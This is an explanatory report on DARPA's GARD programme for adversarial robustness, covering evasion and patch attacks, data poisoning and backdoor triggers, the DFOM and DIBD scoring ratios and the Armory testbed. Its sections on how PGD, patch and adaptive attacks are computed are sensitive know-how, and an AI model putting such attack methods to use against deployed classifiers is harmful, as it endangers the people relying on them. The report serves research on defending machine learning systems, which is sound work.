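# DARPA's GARD programme and its milestones for adversarial robustness

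## What GARD was and why DARPA started it

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds early-stage research by outside teams. DARPA announced it in February 2019 and wound it down in 2024. The programme addressed a weakness of machine learning systems, which can give answers no person would give when someone deliberately alters their inputs or training data. GARD paid universities and companies to explain this weakness, build defences against it and test those defences on shared software. DARPA also set numerical targets for how much accuracy a defence should recover under attack. These targets are useful only if defences are tested against strong attacks, because almost any defence looks good against a weak one.

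### How an attacker deceives a model

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports a 2024 example from Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD. An adversary puts a specially designed sticker on a tank, and software that searches photographs for vehicles then either misses the tank or labels it a school bus. The sticker is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that misleads a model when it appears in the scene. The photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning system gets it wrong. Researchers call this an evasion attack because the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. GARD's documents call it an inference attack, inference being the stage at which a trained model is used.

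Anyone with a copy of the neural network can design the pattern without special knowledge of tanks or buses. The network turns an image's pixel values into scores by arithmetic, so an attacker can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the scores towards a mistake. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method of attack, repeats that calculation many times. The attacker first sets a limit, for instance that no pixel may change by more than 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 256. Each round then shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that favours a mistake and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. After some tens of rounds, the picture may look unchanged to a person while the network classifies it as something else. For a patch, the attacker limits the area instead of the brightness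 and may paint anything inside it. A good patch designer also averages the calculation over many distances and angles, so that the printed sticker still works when the camera moves.

Poisoning attacks come earlier, while the model is still learning. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the University of Maryland's computing institute (UMIACS), describes them as subtle changes to a dataset that cause damaging behaviour in any model trained on it. Some attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger the attacker can use later. For example, if every training picture of a vehicle with a small yellow square on it is labelled "school bus", the finished model may perform well on other vehicles but classify a tank with a yellow square as a school bus.

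DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the solicitation that invited teams to bid for the work, distinguished three kinds of attacker by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights (the numbers the network learned in training). A black-box attacker can only send in inputs and watch the outputs, though with enough queries this may be enough to work out how to change an input to fool the model. A blind attacker can neither see the model nor query it, and so has to build a substitute model, craft the attack on that and hope it also works on the real target. Blind attacks are therefore also called transfer attacks. DARPA thought researchers had neglected them, and considered them important because they defeat any defence that relies only on keeping the model secret.

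Knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, knowing how that defence works. Suppose that a defender blurs every image before classifying it. Perturbations from an ordinary PGD attack may wash out in the blur, and the defence appears to succeed. An adaptive attacker puts the blur into the calculation and finds a perturbation that survives it. Many defences that looked strong in their own papers have failed in this way. (DARPA's solicitation also uses "adaptive" for something else, namely defences that adjust themselves to the attack.)

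The best-known defence in 2019 was adversarial training, which brings the attack into the classroom. At each step of training the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current batch of examples, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered examples right. In mathematical terms the developer looks for weights w that minimise the average, over training examples x with correct labels y, of

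max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y), with δ inside the size limit,

where L is the network's error and δ the attacker's change to the input. PGD takes care of the inner maximum and ordinary training of the outer minimum. DARPA named one version, the "Madry defense", after the MIT researcher Aleksander Madry, as an example of the baseline that new defences would have to beat.

### The problem as DARPA saw it in 2019

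In the solicitation, DARPA described an arms race that defenders were losing. Attacks needed less and less knowledge of their target and were overcoming stronger countermeasures, and each new defence prompted a way around it. Researchers had grown pessimistic, and some theoretical work even suggested that adversarial attacks on deep neural networks, the most common kind of model, were inevitable.

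DARPA put much of the blame on how people built defences. They reacted to particular attacks without a general theory of why models fail, and they judged the results by simple measures that had little to do with security. Adversarial training was a partial exception. Because the developer trains against the worst change within the limit, the protection should hold whatever algorithm an attacker uses to find such a change. But it was slow, since every training step includes an attack, and it covered only the kind of change the developer had chosen in advance. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels at every pixel has had no practice with a sticker that completely changes one corner of the picture and leaves most of it alone, as in Turek's tank example.

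DARPA asked for defences against whole classes of threat and said it would not fund research that dealt only with specific attacks. It gave GARD three objectives: a theoretical foundation for "defensible AI", principled, general defence algorithms, and an evaluation framework that used realistic scenarios to show which defence worked best in each situation and what trade-offs it involved.

Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager who launched GARD, made the public case for it in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She argued that the field had rushed into practical uses while paying little attention to the technology's weaknesses. The announcement gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Siegelmann wanted a defence like the immune system, which fights off an attack and remembers it for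 the next encounter. Her stated goal was very demanding: "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived".

Her successor, Bruce Draper, promised much less. Interviewed in 2023 for the Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, he said he did not think a single, permanently perfect defence was possible, and that nobody had found one in conventional cyber defence either. He expected a continuing contest between attackers and defenders, in which the useful thing was to get the best current defences to everyone quickly and replace them when they failed. By this standard GARD only had to help defenders keep up, whereas Siegelmann's standard required it to end the arms race. The word "Guaranteeing" in the programme's name fits Siegelmann's standard.

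DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) called the techniques essential if the armed forces were to rely on machine learning "in contested environments". (In one place the entry uses the acronym RAIAD instead of GARD, probably a leftover from an earlier name.) Draper also saw a civilian risk, pointing out that an adversary who could make self-driving cars crash all over a city could paralyse it without attacking any military system. He thought Silicon Valley was relatively uninterested because most commercial AI, such as film recommendation, was not yet safety-critical.

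### Two technical areas and an outside evaluator

DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month programme with two technical areas. Technical area 1 covered defence. Its theoretical half, 1.1, was to identify what makes models vulnerable and derive limits on how well a defence can perform under a given threat. The other half, 1.2, which DARPA called the heart of the programme, was to produce working defences. Technical area 2 covered the testbed, the common software on which all those defences would run, along with baseline defences and a library of published attacks.

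DARPA expected to choose several teams for the first area and one for the second. An organisation could bid for both, but if it won any defence work it could have no part in the testbed, because DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. For the same reasons, it assigned the evaluations to a Government Evaluator, a role it did not open to bids. The Evaluator was to devise the tests, called Evaluation Scenarios, and run them on the testbed. Each scenario was to specify a threat and the constraints on attacker and defender. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world, and the rest could be digital or simulated. Reviews came twice a year, with the main ones towards the end of each phase.

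The scenarios were to grow harder in several ways at once:

| Phase | Length | Sensors | What the phase introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One camera or one audio source | Detecting, locating and classifying objects; classifying sounds; identifying speakers; inference and poisoning attacks |
| 2 | 18 months | Several of the same kind, such as multiple cameras | Prediction tasks; black-box attacks; combinations of attacks; backdoors; a demand for fewer missed detections |
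| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds together, such as audio with video | White-box attacks; active and adaptive defences; stronger resistance to attackers who aim at one particular wrong answer |

An active defence is one that can collect more data. For example, a system that detects a possible patch might move its camera to view it from the side, where the pattern no longer works. Extra sensors should help in a similar way, because the attacker then has to fool both a camera and a depth sensor with the same object. But they also give the attacker more targets, and DARPA expected to explore simultaneous attacks in the later phases.

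DARPA listed black-box attacks as an increase in the attacker's power for phase 2 and white-box attacks as a further increase for phase 3. Elsewhere in the solicitation it described scenarios with a range of attacker knowledge, so the evaluators may have mixed the levels from the start. But if they kept to the listed order, a team could pass its first two main reviews before facing an attacker with full knowledge of its model.

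### What the programme covered and left out

Every defence team had to work on still images and either audio or video, and could add another type of data, such as text, infrared or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). DARPA wanted image datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, because it thought much of the earlier work had used data too simple to show whether a defence would work in a large system. The phase 1 audio test was to include identifying individuals among 20 speakers who shared an accent and a language, so that a model could not rely on those differences. Teams could address inference attacks, poisoning or both. They also had to account for computing time and energy, since a slow defence would be of no use in a moving vehicle.

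DARPA excluded data theft and the extraction of private information from models, because GARD dealt only with attacks that cause wrong behaviour. It also excluded ordinary cybersecurity, even for systems that contain machine learning, and robustness to random noise. An attacker who adds noise to a picture can reliably produce the one pattern in billions that fools a network, which random noise will almost never do. Methods that only detect an attack did not qualify by themselves, but a team could use detection as part of a larger defence.

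Two more limits affect what GARD's results could mean. DARPA classed the programme as basic research and excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets. The experiments therefore used civilian data, and the tank and the school bus only illustrate the purpose of the work. The funded teams also could not invent new attacks to advance their research. GARD would rely on published attacks, and the testbed team would add and adapt new ones as they appeared.

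### People, teams and money

Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over from Siegelmann shortly before work began. He told the Open Source Initiative in a 2023 interview that the manager who had just set up the project had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. He did not name his predecessor, but the 2019 announcement and the solicitation both list Siegelmann as programme manager. Draper was still in charge in May 2022, when DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed him as project lead. DARPA limits programme managers to five years, and in the interview Draper expected to return to his university in about six months.

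Draper said GARD had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing. IBM, with a team partly in Ireland, was a main developer of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences for people who build models. Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor, was responsible for Armory, the testbed for people who evaluate models. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supplied datasets, and Google researchers wrote tutorials on how to build and test a defence. On its programme page, *GARD*, DARPA credits these four and the University of Chicago for the shared tools, but does not link the university to a particular one. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of the testbed, datasets and tools in December of that year.

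Intel (2020) announced in April 2020 that it would lead one of GARD's defence teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel was the prime contractor in what it called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. In the first phase, the two partners worked on object detection in images and video using "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". Roughly, a real bus takes up a plausible place in the scene, is still there in the next frame and appears among things that go with buses. A detection that fails such checks is suspect.

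Another team, led by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland, had $3.1 million over four years. According to UMIACS, it set out to improve defences against both evasion and poisoning, to prove mathematically that some defences would stop certain attacks, and to extend the theory of why models are vulnerable. Goldstein also wanted to study systems such as copyright detectors and stock market bots, whose security nobody had examined as far as he knew.

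DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal year 2019 and requested $17.2 million for 2020, when work on the defences and the testbed was due to start. The 2020 figure was about 8 per cent of DARPA's request for basic research in mathematics and computer science, and close to the $16.8 million for a neighbouring programme on common sense in machines. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and, as DefenseScoop reports from the budget papers, nothing for 2025.

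The programme seems to have run slightly behind schedule. DARPA had told bidders to assume a start on 1 December 2019, which would have ended phase 1 in November 2020, phase 2 in May 2022 and the whole programme in November 2023. Intel made its announcement four months after that assumed start, and in 2023 Draper still expected DARPA's funding to run into 2024. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) puts GARD's announcement in January 2022, almost three years too late, perhaps through confusion with the release of the tools a few weeks earlier. By the time that article appeared, DARPA had begun to hand some of the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

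## How the programme defined robustness in numbers

DARPA defined robustness numerically in the metrics section of its solicitation. Evaluators were to measure accuracy under four conditions, combine the results into two ratios and compare the ratios with targets for each phase. On several standard tasks, even a perfect defence would have missed the final target.

### Four accuracies and two ratios

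Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system gets right. DARPA needed it for the same task under four conditions:

- N, with no attack and no defence
- P, under attack with no defence
- B, under attack with a baseline defence that already existed
- M, under attack with the new defence

For example, a hypothetical classifier of vehicle photographs gets 95 per cent of them right, so N = 0.95. A PGD attack with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels makes it wrong every time, so P = 0. Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack to 45 per cent, so B = 0.45. A team then builds a filter that cleans each image before classification. With the filter, the system gets 76 per cent right under attack, so M = 0.76.

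The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P) = 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80

A useless defence scores 0, one that restores everything scores 1, and one that makes matters worse has a negative score. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the new defence's gain by the baseline's gain:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P) = 0.76 / 0.45 = 1.69

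Any value above 1 means that the new defence beats the old one, which DARPA called the ultimate goal of a defence.

Raw accuracy under attack would have been a poor measure for a programme that covered photographs, speech and video. Suppose two defences both reach 60 per cent accuracy under attack. One works on a speaker identification task where the undefended system scores 99 per cent normally and 40 per cent under attack, so the defence recovers about a third of the lost accuracy (DFOM 0.34). The other works on photographs, where the undefended system falls from 80 per cent to zero, so it recovers three quarters (DFOM 0.75).

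*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula under the name "defense recovery" and applies it to simulated robots, where attacks reduce a task score or success rate. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey of attacks on graph-learning systems, lists robustness merit, which is M − P, and a damage-prevention measure that compares a defender's losses with no attack, under attack, and under attack with a defence.

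Another advantage of DFOM is that nobody can compute it without N. Papers on robust models usually report the defended model's accuracy with and without an attack but omit how well an ordinary model would have done, as Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench*. DIBD also requires a team to run somebody else's defence on the same task under the same attack before it can report any improvement.

### The targets for each phase

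DARPA set these goals for the three phases:

| Type of data | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | DFOM > 0.3, DIBD > 1.3 | DFOM > 0.7, DIBD > 2 | DFOM > 0.95, DIBD > 3 |
| Sound | DFOM > 0.3, DIBD > 1.3 | DFOM > 0.7, DIBD > 10 | DFOM > 0.95, DIBD > 100 |
| Video | DFOM > 0.3, DIBD > 1.3 | DFOM > 0.7, DIBD > 10 | DFOM > 0.95, DIBD > 100 |

The hypothetical filter would pass Phase 1 comfortably. In Phase 2 it would meet the DFOM target for images (0.80 against 0.7) but miss the DIBD target (1.69 against 2).

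That verdict holds only if a defence had to meet both numbers. This seems the more natural reading, because DARPA's table gives both values for every phase and the text mentions DFOM and DIBD targets together. But DARPA printed each pair with a slash, as in ">0.3/1.3", and described the goals as using "the DFOM or DIBD metrics". If either number was enough, the filter passes Phase 2.

DARPA did not explain the numbers. The very high DIBD targets for sound and video probably reflect how little work existed in 2019, when a hundredfold improvement may have looked possible from such a low starting point. According to the solicitation, the literature on deceiving audio systems was a fraction of the size of that on images and included no physical attacks or defences, and most video tools were image methods applied frame by frame.

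### How a perfect defence can fail

The two ratios share a numerator, so one determines the other once the baseline is known. Let b be the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers:

b = (B − P) / (N − P)

This is just the baseline's own DFOM. Dividing the new defence's DFOM by it cancels N − P and leaves (M − P) / (B − P), so

DIBD = DFOM / b

A perfect defence has M = N and a DFOM of 1. Its DIBD is therefore 1/b, and no better score is available. For the invented classifier b = 0.45/0.95 = 0.47, which puts the ceiling at 2.1. A defence that completely cancelled the attack would miss the Phase 3 image target of 3. (M can exceed N if the defended system is also a better classifier in general. Even if it never made a mistake, though, its DIBD would be 1/0.45, or 2.2.)

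So the Phase 3 image target is out of reach unless the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video the baseline has to recover less than a hundredth. The same algebra shows which of the two targets is harder to meet at a given b:

| Phase and data | DIBD target | DIBD is the harder target when b is above | Even a perfect defence fails when b reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
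| 1, all types | 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 2, images | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2, sound and video | 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3, images | 3 | 0.317 | 0.333 |
| 3, sound and video | 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |

In Phase 1 the two targets make sense together. Over a wide range of baselines, a team has to beat the existing method by 30 per cent and can do so. By Phase 3 the DIBD target hardly works as a separate test. If b is 0.3, any image defence that meets the DFOM target of 0.95 has a DIBD of at least 3.17 and passes automatically. No defence can pass if b is 0.34. The DIBD target adds an achievable requirement only when b is between 0.317 and 0.333.

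A charitable explanation is that DARPA expected b to fall as the attacks grew stronger. A baseline that works with one camera and against a limited attacker might recover almost nothing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and more computing power. This would fit the sound and video columns, where the targets imply an ever weaker baseline. It fits the image column less well, because the value of b at which the two targets coincide rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and then falls only slightly.

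### What real baselines recover

DARPA gave the Madry defence as an example of a baseline, with the size of the perturbation depending on the dataset. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the paper's larger network scored 95.2 per cent when not attacked and 3.5 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack of up to 8 brightness levels. Adversarial training raised the score under the same attack to 45.8 per cent. These figures give b = 0.46 and a highest possible DIBD of 2.17, very close to the values for the invented classifier.

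On this benchmark the targets translate into the following accuracies under attack:

| Phase | M needed for the DFOM target | M needed for the DIBD target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 130.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the Madry defence had already far exceeded the Phase 1 DFOM target two years before the solicitation, so only the DIBD target was a real constraint in that phase. In Phase 3, meeting the DIBD target would require an accuracy of 130 per cent, which is impossible.

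The baseline's strength varies widely with the test, however. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack. That makes b about 0.9, so a perfect defence would miss even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai and colleagues, 2018) measured the Madry defence on photographs of house numbers, where it scored 40.4 per cent with one network design and 19.6 per cent with another. If an undefended network would fall from 95 per cent to zero, the highest possible DIBD is 2.4 with the first design and 4.8 with the second. The evaluators' choice of network could therefore make the Phase 3 target possible or impossible.

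They could also do it by choosing the size of the attack. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that, under a five-step PGD attack, the Madry group's public CIFAR-10 network is 76.6 per cent accurate when each pixel may change by 1 per cent of the brightness range, 31.3 per cent at 5 per cent and 13.0 per cent at 10 per cent. If we again assume that the undefended network drops to zero at the larger sizes, the ceiling on DIBD is just over 3 for a 5 per cent change and about 7 for 10 per cent.

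Larger attacks do not make the targets easier to meet in any useful sense, because they also degrade the image. At an attack size of 50 per cent, the public network scores 0.12 per cent, and the formula would allow a DIBD of several hundred. No classifier could achieve that DIBD because, as Madry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey.

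The attacker's knowledge matters just as much, and the targets conflict with DARPA's plan to start with weaker attackers. In Madry and colleagues' blind attacks, changes made using one ordinary network reduced another's accuracy to zero, while the adversarially trained network kept 86.0 per cent accuracy. That makes b about 0.90 and the ceiling 1.11, below the Phase 1 target. A new defence therefore had almost no room to improve on the old one against the kind of attacker that DARPA thought researchers had neglected.

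When the changes came from an adversarially trained copy, the undefended network did better (79.7 per cent) than the defended one (64.2 per cent). This makes B − P negative, so a new defence that reached 90 per cent would have a DIBD of −0.66 even though it was the best of the three.

Baselines have also improved since 2019. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) includes CIFAR-10 results from 42 to 73 per cent at the usual limit, though under PGD attacks of different lengths. One of the 186 robust models that Bunzel tallied from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If that model were the baseline and N and P stayed as Madry and colleagues measured them, the ceiling would be 1.28. On ImageNet, which is closer to the scale DARPA wanted, the average robust model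 in Bunzel's tally scores 46.7 per cent against changes of 4 levels, and a typical undefended model of the same design scores 83.1 per cent without an attack. If the attack reduces the undefended model's score to zero, b is 0.56 and the ceiling is 1.8.

These figures suggest that DIBD scores are not directly comparable across scenarios, although DARPA preferred the measure for that purpose. It reasoned that a consistent baseline would account for how defensible each scenario was. Dividing by the baseline does remove one difference between tasks, but it also gives them different maximum scores. A perfect defence scores 1.1 on one task and 7 on another, so a DIBD of 1.1 may be the best possible result or a trivial one.

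A very weak baseline can also make a new defence look better than it is. Adversarial training against small changes, for example, may give almost no protection against a patch. Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent without a patch, and that on patched images the undefended system scores 10 per cent, the baseline 11 and the new defence 30. The DIBD is 20, twice the Phase 2 target for video, although the defence has recovered only a quarter of the loss. Such a defence would miss the DFOM target, which is the best argument for having set both targets.

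The score also becomes unstable. For example, if the undefended system got 10 of 1,000 sound clips right under attack, the baseline 15 and the new defence 920, the DIBD would be 182. If the baseline happened to get 10 more clips right, the DIBD would drop to 61 and the defence would fail Phase 3.

### How far accuracy under attack can rise

The DFOM target of 0.95 does not depend on a baseline, so it is at least possible in principle. The question is whether anything could reach it. On Madry and colleagues' figures it requires 90.6 per cent accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images, and reached 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack. That is a DFOM of roughly 0.77 and a DIBD of 1.66, enough for Phase 1 and for half of Phase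 2. (The comparison is rough because AutoAttack is somewhat stronger than the PGD attack behind the older figures.)

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to many training runs to predict how accuracy on attacked images would change with more data and computing power. The curves level off near 90 per cent. To see why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy across all 10,000 images was 90.5 per cent, assuming that people would also classify the other 7,371 correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attacks had changed them so much that they no longer showed what their labels named.

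By this estimate a person has a DFOM of about 0.95, which is the Phase 3 threshold. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, but the result suggests that DARPA's final image target is equivalent to human performance, at least on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching it by scaling up current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. After removing the invalid images, they estimated human accuracy at 96.5 per cent and their network's at 79.5 per cent, so a cleaner test would make it possible to score above the threshold, but the network would still be far below it.

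Neither ratio includes the defended system's accuracy when nobody attacks it. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network on ordinary images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Bunzel found average losses of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet among models whose exact design had a published undefended score. Two defences with the same M have the same DFOM even if one scores 94 per cent on ordinary images and the other 80. That difference would matter a great deal to a user who meets an attacker only once in a thousand images.

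The high Phase 3 target limits this loss indirectly. A competent attacker can leave alone any image that the system already gets wrong, so accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy without an attack. A network with 87.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary images therefore cannot have a DFOM above 0.91. The Phase 1 and 2 targets are low enough to allow much larger losses.

### The attack behind the score

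All of this takes M as given, but M depends on how hard somebody tried to break the new defence. In the invented filter example, the 76 per cent came from a fixed attack aimed at the classifier without the filter. An adaptive attacker, who takes the filter into account, might bring accuracy down to, say, 19 per cent.

| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| DFOM | 0.80 | 0.20 |
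| DIBD | 1.69 | 0.42 |

The defence, N, P and B are the same in both columns. The defence meets both Phase 1 targets in one column and neither in the other, where it does less than half as well as the baseline. P does not reveal the problem, because P = 0 shows only that the attack defeats a system with no defence, not that it is strong against this one. In a real case, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced a defence's accuracy from the published 48 per cent to zero by tuning the attack.

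One of DARPA's auxiliary quantities was N − M, the accuracy still missing with the defence in place. DARPA called it "net defense effectiveness", which is confusing because a good defence makes it small. DARPA also warned that it "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". If an attack lowers accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent and the defence does nothing, N − M is just 2 points, which makes the defence look good.

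A defence that does nothing has M = P, so its DFOM and DIBD are both zero however weak the attack. But the ratios can still give a high score to a defence that works only against a weak attack, and Madry and colleagues' results contain an example. They trained one network on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step where PGD takes many small ones. When tested with FGSM, this network scored 95.1 per cent, compared with 32.7 for the undefended network and 56.1 for the PGD-trained one. If the FGSM-trained network is the new defence and the PGD-trained one is the baseline, the DFOM is 0.998 and the DIBD is 2.67. Those values meet both Phase 2 targets for images, and the DFOM also meets the Phase 3 target. Under 20-step PGD, the same network got every image wrong and its DFOM was −0.04.

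Zhang and colleagues compute recovery twice, once for attacks that ignore the defence and once for attacks that account for it, and report the gap. For the invented filter, the gap would be 0.6. In their tests on simulated robots, image compression and a smoothing filter recovered the most performance against attackers who ignored them, but lost much of that benefit against attackers who accounted for them. Adding random noise had a smaller gap, but only because it had recovered little to begin with, so the gap is useful only alongside the recovery score.

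Cai and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting an image as correct only if the system withstood every attack they tried on it. DARPA could have written either rule into its definitions, but its formulas allow M to come from any attack. GARD restricted attacks to published ones without specifying how closely anyone had to tailor them to a new defence.

### The 90th percentile rule

DFOM and DIBD vary with the images used in the test, so DARPA asked teams to present them as histograms over random samples of inputs. It added that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile of resulting values", which can be read in two nearly opposite ways.

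The strict reading requires 90 per cent of the samples to meet the target. The lenient reading requires the 90th percentile of the scores to meet it, so only the best tenth of the samples need to. The wording is closer to the lenient reading, but the stated purpose, to account for statistical variability, fits the strict one much better, because the lenient rule would let a team pass if a tenth of its samples scored well by chance.

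This ambiguity matters more with smaller samples, and DARPA did not fix the sample size. For the Phase 2 DFOM target of 0.7, with samples of 100 images, N at 0.95 and P at zero, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.05. A defence would then need an average DFOM of 0.76 to pass the strict version and 0.64 to pass the lenient one. With samples of 10,000 images, the thresholds are 0.706 and 0.694, so the ambiguity hardly matters.

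Neither reading covers an attacker who chooses the conditions, because the percentile describes random inputs under one given attack. An adversary would look for the vehicles, angles and lighting in which the defence does worst.

### Costs, errors and room for judgement

DARPA described robustness as having several objectives and listed further things to measure. Evaluators were to record what each attack required, such as access to the model, the number of queries or the number of poisoned training samples. They were also to record the time, computation and energy that each defence used, with separate figures for training and running it. They were to report computation both as a theoretical count of operations, in the best, average and worst case, and as hours on standard hardware.

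A defence may not be worth having if it takes too much computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a round of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. Training their best network to sort thumbnails into ten classes took more than 10^21 operations, which its DFOM does not reflect.

For defences that include an attack detector, DARPA also wanted three kinds of error counted separately. Type I is a false alarm and type II is a miss. Type III, in DARPA's own usage, concerns targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The distinction matters because systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, a user may more easily survive a system mistaking a tank for a truck than mistaking it for a school bus. DARPA later demanded fewer type II and type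 III errors, but gave no figures for these reductions or for any of the costs.

DARPA left the weighing of these measures to judgement. Each Evaluation Scenario could put more emphasis on computation or penalise some errors more than others, and DARPA would consider all the measures, including any that a team proposed, when deciding whether the team had missed, met or exceeded a goal. Its example was a defence that beats its target but needs too much computation to be practical. An evaluator could also use the clause to excuse a team for missing a DIBD of 3 if the baseline already recovered half the lost accuracy, and would have had to do so on tests like CIFAR-10.

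## What the Armory testbed measured

Armory, GARD's testbed, produced the four accuracies used in DARPA's formulas. Its developers published three of them for many tasks: accuracy without an attack (N), under attack with no defence (P) and under attack with a simple baseline defence (B). There seems to be no public table of the fourth, M, for the defences DARPA funded. The other three still show what a team would have needed to achieve, and on many tasks no defence could have met the later targets.

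### How an evaluation runs

Someone who wants to test a defence first writes a configuration file, a short text file with a section for each part of the experiment. A sample file in the Armory repository, for a classifier of handwritten digits, specifies:

- the dataset (MNIST)
- the model and the file that holds its trained weights
- the attack (a single-step gradient attack) and its limit, a change of 0.2 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1
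- the defence (none, in this case)
- the metrics (accuracy and the largest change to any pixel)
- the scenario, meaning the program that runs this kind of test
- the container and hardware to use

The user then types one command. Armory reads the file and starts the container, a sealed package with fixed versions of the software libraries. The scenario program runs inside the container and loads the data, the model and any defence. It measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, runs the attack to alter them, measures accuracy again and saves the results. Three such runs provide all the values that DFOM and DIBD require. The run with no defence gives N and P, the run with the baseline gives B, and the run with the new defence gives M.

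Armory users can swap one attack or defence for another by editing a few lines. According to Armory's documentation, this works because the developers wrote each one as a subclass of its counterpart in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), so it accepts and returns data in the same form. For instance, every evasion attack has a "generate" function that takes a batch of inputs and returns altered ones. ART's detectors of poisoned data share a function that compares their results with the true list of clean and poisoned examples and counts the mistakes.

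The same design allows adaptive attacks, but someone has to write them. The repository includes three short tutorials. In one, the defence blanks out a random half of each image, so the attack averages its calculation over 100 random blankings. In another, the defence rounds pixel values, which leaves the attacker no usable gradient, so the attack uses a copy of the model without the rounding.

Armory let a defence team and the evaluators run the same attack on the same data with the same library versions. In 2020 its developers removed sources of chance variation, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. For example, they fixed which training examples the poisoning attack altered and stopped shuffling the test data. For Witches' Brew, a slow poisoning attack, Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning* describes how to save and reload the poisoned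 dataset so that every defence can face identical data. Such consistency was still rare elsewhere years later. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found it nearly impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly across existing studies of object detectors.

Results from different Armory versions are harder to compare because the developers kept changing attacks, models and test sets. Version 0.14.2 made a patch attack on object detectors more effective, so an unchanged defence could score worse after the update. Until version 0.15.3, a bug in the Witches' Brew scenario also gave the attack an untrained model, which probably weakened the attack and made any defence look better.

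### The scenarios and how they changed

Each Evaluation Scenario combined a task with an attacker and a way of keeping score. The version of Armory's *Scenarios* updated to January 2022 and the later version of Armory's *Scenarios* together cover these tasks:

| Task | Data | Baseline defence | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead scene classification | RESISC-45: aerial images of 45 kinds of scene | JPEG compression | Accuracy |
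| Land classification from radar and optical images | So2Sat: 17 local climate zones | JPEG compression | Accuracy |
| Speaker identification | LibriSpeech: 40 speakers | None listed | Accuracy |
| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | MP3 compression | Word error rate, later also meaning |
| Action recognition in video | UCF101: 13,320 clips of 101 actions | Video compression | Accuracy |
| Object detection | xView satellite images; APRICOT and DAPRICOT patch photographs; CARLA simulated scenes | JPEG compression | Average precision |
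| Pedestrian tracking | CARLA simulated videos | Video or JPEG compression | Overlap with the true position |
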